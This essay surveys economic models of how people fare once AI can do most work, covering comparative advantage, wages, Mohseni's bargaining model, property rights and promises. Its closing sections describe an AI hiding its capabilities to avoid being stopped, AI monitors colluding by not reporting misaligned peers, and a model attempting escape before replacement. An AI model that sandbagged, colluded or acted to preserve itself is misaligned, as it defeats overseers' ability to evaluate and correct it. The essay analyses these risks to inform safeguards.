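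People still keep horses, mostly for pleasure. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that people might similarly keep some jobs in entertainment, sport and companionship, but that nothing guarantees enough of them for everyone who wants one. The comparison is limited because horses couldn't vote, own land or go on strike, but it does show what can happen to a useful animal when its owners find something better and nobody has a duty to keep it.

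### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the usual economic reason to expect that people will remain worth trading with. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for someone else. Even a worker who is worse than everyone at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

Smith imagines an AI doctor that produces $1,000 of value an hour with one unit of computing power, while a human doctor produces only $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour doing electrical engineering. Total value is then highest, at $2,200 an hour, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

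Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily change this. Smith argues that as AI makes society richer, people will find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for a less valuable job will still mean giving up a more valuable one. The human doctor might even be very well paid.

The argument holds only if AI is limited by something people don't also need. Smith says computing power is such a limit, but energy is not. Suppose the energy that supports the doctor for an hour could instead run more AI that would produce $500. The AI's owners could then outbid her for the energy, and her comparative advantage in medicine wouldn't help her. Smith accepts that it could make economic sense to starve people in order to make more AI. A participant in the forum discussion *AGI will not make labor worthless* says people would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory".

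Smith doubts that this will happen. Chip factories are very expensive, and the cost of building one has tended to double every four years, so something other than energy may continue to limit computing power. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay two years later, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the energy and land that data centres use. The essay assumes that people will own the AI systems and receive the profits, and he worries that this might not last.

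### Wages when machines can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models wages in an economy where computers can do every job and computing power keeps growing. He finds that people can still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to do the same work with computing power.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and replacing each one takes one unit of computing power. A unit produces $50,000 a year, so each worker earns $50,000.

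| Units of computing power | Total output | Each worker earns | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,900 | $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Wages stay the same while the economy grows a hundredfold. If all the workers went on strike, output would fall by 10% in the first row but by only 0.1% in the second, so they lose almost all their power to disrupt the economy even though their pay has not fallen.

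Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't preserve a growing role for people. If AI did some jobs and people did all the rest, AI's output would keep growing while people's output stayed fixed. It would then be worth using AI for any of the people's work that growth depended on. People might keep some jobs to themselves, but only jobs the economy can grow without.

He expects average wages to be higher than they were before such AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this much less certain. They point out that his results hold only if AI also replaces materials, space and energy, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid the full value of their work. The $50,000 in the example would also buy less if food and electricity prices rose a hundredfold.

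### Mohseni's model

Mohseni asks when people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. His model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI, and the outcome depends on six quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Independence (θ) | The share of its output the AI could produce without people's help |
| Cost to the AI (γ) | The share of its output people could make it lose if bargaining failed |
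| Cost to people (δ) | The share of their earlier welfare people would lose if bargaining failed |
| Bargaining power (p) | Other advantages of the AI, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself |
| Alignment (α) | The weight the AI gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal |
| Capability (κ) | How much the AI produces towards its goal from each unit of resources |

People's welfare from a share *x* of the resources is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, *s* is 4 and people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

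Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it. With an independence of 0.6, it would lose 40% of its output without their help, so it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep that help. People need only 25%, so both sides can gain from a deal. With an independence of 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20%, and no deal it would accept could make people as well off as before. Trade alone can therefore protect people only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. (This assumes that people can do their work with a quarter of the resources or less.)

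An AI's capability doesn't affect whether this condition holds. If an AI becomes ten times as productive without becoming more independent, its output grows tenfold both with people's help and without it. A very capable AI that still needed people to build its chips might therefore have to treat them well, while a less capable one that could maintain itself would not have to.

The ability to hurt the AI also helps people. They can do as well as before if

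0.25 < 1 − θ + γ.

If the AI is fully independent, people are protected only if they can destroy more than a quarter of its output. Suppose they can destroy 5 units. That is half of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, which is enough to protect them, but it is only 5% for an AI with a capability of 100, which is too little. For this protection to last, people's ability to do damage would have to grow as fast as the AI's output.

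### Why a possible deal may still be a bad one

Two sides may not settle on a deal that would benefit both. Suppose the AI's independence is only 0.3, so it would be willing to give up 70% of the resources. Suppose also that it has nearly all the bargaining power and that people would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining failed. The AI then needs to give them only about 9.5% of the resources, which leaves them close to half their earlier welfare. They accept because refusing would leave them slightly worse off.

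Competition between AIs for people's help could raise people's share to as much as 70% in this example. But if the AIs needed no help, competition wouldn't raise the share. Copies of one model, or models run by one company, might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

If an AI needs work that any of several groups of people could do, the groups will underbid one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. An AI could therefore depend heavily on human labour and still pay very little for it. Workers would do better if they all bargained together, or if one group controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere.

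Mohseni gives an example where 5% of people control the chips and other inputs that an AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, they stay as well off as before AI until its independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay as well off as before when independence is only 0.5. This difference depends on his assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and loses more if bargaining fails. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that a company's control over its AI protects everybody.

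### How much alignment an independent AI needs

Suppose the AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it. It will leave them a quarter of the resources only if it cares enough about their welfare to accept the loss. This share takes 0.25κ from its own goal and gives people a welfare of 0.63 instead of zero. The AI's alignment therefore has to satisfy

0.63 × α > 0.25κ × (1 − α).

The table gives the minimum alignment this implies.

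| Capability | Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 25% | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 0.997 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

At the minimum alignment of 0.80, the AI gives people's welfare about four times as much weight as its own goal, and at 0.975 it gives about 40 times as much. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements for the first two rows rise to 0.87 and 0.985. These numbers depend on the units in which the model measures welfare and output, so they can't be used as exact thresholds for real AIs.

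The rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with the value people get from that unit. This would be true of a paperclip maximiser, but not of an AI that wanted to run one laboratory, because it would have little use for resources beyond what the laboratory needed. The last row of the table shows that the premise also fails if resources become more productive for people as fast as they do for the AI.

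Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. About 42% of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the AI's goal was insatiable, and none did when the value of its goal did not grow with its capability. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the conclusion relies on the premise that the AI's goal is insatiable. Some AI goals probably would be, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but training might also produce goals that are easy to satisfy.

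Even if developers build an AI that is aligned enough, it may not stay common. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned variant gives some resources to people, and a misaligned variant keeps everything unless somebody catches it. Misaligned variants spread if

chance of detection × share removed on detection < share that aligned variants give to people.

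Suppose aligned variants give people 25% of their resources, and monitors remove 40% of a misaligned variant's resources when they catch it. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, those variants lose 20% on average, which is less than aligned variants give away, so misaligned variants spread. If monitors catch 70%, the average loss rises to 28%, and misaligned variants die out.

This changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population and misaligned ones don't report each other. In the example with 70% detection, misaligned variants would take over if they ever exceeded about 11% of the population, because too few honest monitors would remain. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population. The condition may not describe developers' choices well, since developers can reject a model for reasons unrelated to how many resources it keeps.

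### Where Mohseni and Thompson disagree

Thompson's patient ruler taxes people it doesn't care about, while Mohseni's fully independent AI leaves such people nothing unless they can hurt it. The results differ mainly because Thompson and Mohseni make different assumptions about what the stronger party could do with the resources people use.

Suppose people run a zinc mine and an AI takes 50 tonnes a year from them in tax. If the AI seized the mine and the power supply, its own machines could extract 60 tonnes a year. Thompson would reply that using the machines in the mine means giving up what they could produce elsewhere. If that were worth 30 tonnes a year, seizing the mine would gain the AI only 30 tonnes, so it would do better to keep collecting 50 in tax.

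But the AI could also build more machines. If extra machines cost the equivalent of 5 tonnes a year, it would gain 55 tonnes by seizing the mine, which is more than the tax. Thompson's reply works if machines are scarce, but fails if the mine and the power are scarce. Smith makes the same exception to comparative advantage.

Mohseni assumes that a fully independent AI loses output with every unit of resources it leaves to people. Thompson assumes that the AI gets more by leaving them enough to keep producing. Neither has shown which assumption would be true of a superintelligent AI. Thompson's seems more plausible while AI still depends on scarce chips and human workers, but it is hard to see why that assumption would remain true once AI could build everything it needed with few resources.

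Thompson asks whether an AI would refrain from taking everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as before AI. A population that survived under a 50% tax could therefore meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

### Whether people would be cheap to keep

One reply to Mohseni is that AI could make the economy so productive that people need only a tiny part of it. The last row of the alignment table supports this, because an AI that cared moderately about people would be much more willing to give up 2.5% of the resources than 25%. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even 2.5%. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

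Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Governments today rarely have reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way. The fewer decisions people controlled, the less an AI would gain by getting rid of them.

This may well be right about deliberate attacks. But many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers and loggers who had no quarrel with them and wanted only the land. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere, but he thinks an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources too. It might not need force, since it could outbid people for land and energy. That would not be exploitation, because people would be free to refuse its offers, but those who owned no land could still end up much poorer.

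Barnett also argued that satisfying people who care only about consumption takes few resources, so an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but says many people also want to be able to correct the AI. This is harder to grant, because a correction might stop the AI from pursuing its goal. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI has all the bargaining power and could otherwise achieve its goal completely. If giving people full control means a 10% chance that they correct the AI, it will agree only if its alignment is at least 0.17. If they are certain to correct it, the minimum is 0.67. People may therefore need an AI that cares about them even if its goals are modest.

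### Law, property rights and promises

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts. An AI that could earn and keep money would have something to lose by attacking people. Without trade, the AI in their model gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

If legal rights let the AI earn another 300 a year by trading with people, and its discount factor is 0.9, that future trade is worth 3,000 today. Peace is then worth 6,000, and the AI does better by keeping it. If the AI needed people less and earned only 100 a year from this trade, peace would be worth 4,000 and the AI would do better by attacking. The break-even point is 200 a year. Property rights could make a large difference while people have something to sell, but these rights can't create demand for human work. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein leave out the most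 capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking them.

Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that people could live on income from what they owned, provided that they and AIs accepted the same law. AIs might want secure property so that they could trade with one another, and a general rule against theft could protect people too. But AIs could agree to respect one another's property while taking people's. Hume's examples show that this is possible, since the men who denied women property still had property laws among themselves. People would be safer if AIs couldn't exclude them from these protections without weakening everyone else's rights, perhaps because people and AIs owned the same companies.

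Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law. If people can no longer punish an AI, then either another AI that cares about people must do it, or the first AI must have built-in limits on what it will do. Both options require alignment, which the law was meant to replace.

People might instead ask an AI, while they can still switch it off, to promise them a share of what it gains if they let it become a superintelligence. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that the AI would have no reason to keep this promise once nobody could punish it. Humans often keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them, but the essay attributes this to an instinct that evolved because a good reputation was usually useful. It argues that there is little reason to expect AI training to produce the same instinct. It adds that a weaker AI might sincerely make a promise that its more intelligent successor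 felt no need to keep, just as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

The essay compares the problem to buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth buying only if the chance that it works is above 80%. The seller's word doesn't help, because a dishonest seller would say the same thing. Similarly, even if an AI could bind itself, people can't tell a binding commitment from an empty one. This seems a strong objection to relying on a promise alone. It is weaker against arrangements that pay people in advance or leave them able to punish the AI if it breaks its word.

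### The danger of the transition

The promise matters most while AI is becoming independent. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have shown how a shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. The rising side would like to promise to offer good terms later, but the declining side can't trust it to do so once it is stronger. The declining side may therefore fight while it still has a chance of winning.

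Suppose people and an AI share an output of 100, with 60 going to people and 40 to the AI. If people let the AI develop further, output will rise to 1,000, but the AI will then be able to limit their share to 20. People do better by stopping its development and keeping their 60. Both sides would be better off if development continued and people got 100 and the AI 900, but people have no reason to expect the AI to give them 100 when it could give them 20.

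Mohseni finds that making an AI somewhat more aligned can make this problem worse. In one example, he assumed an AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100 and varied how independent it would become and how much bargaining power it would have. He then counted the cases where people stopped its development even though both sides could have gained by continuing.

| AI's alignment | Cases where people stopped it |
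|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

An AI with an alignment of 0.8 gives people very good terms at first, so they have more to lose when it becomes stronger. Only an almost perfectly aligned AI will still give them terms that good after that. These percentages also depend on the choice of cases.

An AI that expects people to stop it has a reason to hide how capable it is. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it, and tests have a 30% chance of exposing an attempt to hide. It will hide its capability if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 70. In Mohseni's model, people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. An aligned AI then has as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately do worse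 on capability tests.

Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to stop an AI based on capability alone. A rule that also considered how well developers had checked the AI's goals would give an aligned AI more reason to be open, if the checks were reliable. He also recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for things such as labour, chips and electricity. An AI could improve greatly on capability tests while still needing people for all three, or become able to maintain its own data centres without improving much on the tests.

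An AI may also be the declining side. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months can't wait until it is strong enough to be sure of escaping. If it cared about its own future, it might try early despite poor odds, while a model that expected to keep its position could wait. The developer might make an early attempt less attractive by promising to preserve the old model or give some weight to its goals. But the model would have to trust that promise, and it might be no better able to check it than people are to check the model's promises.
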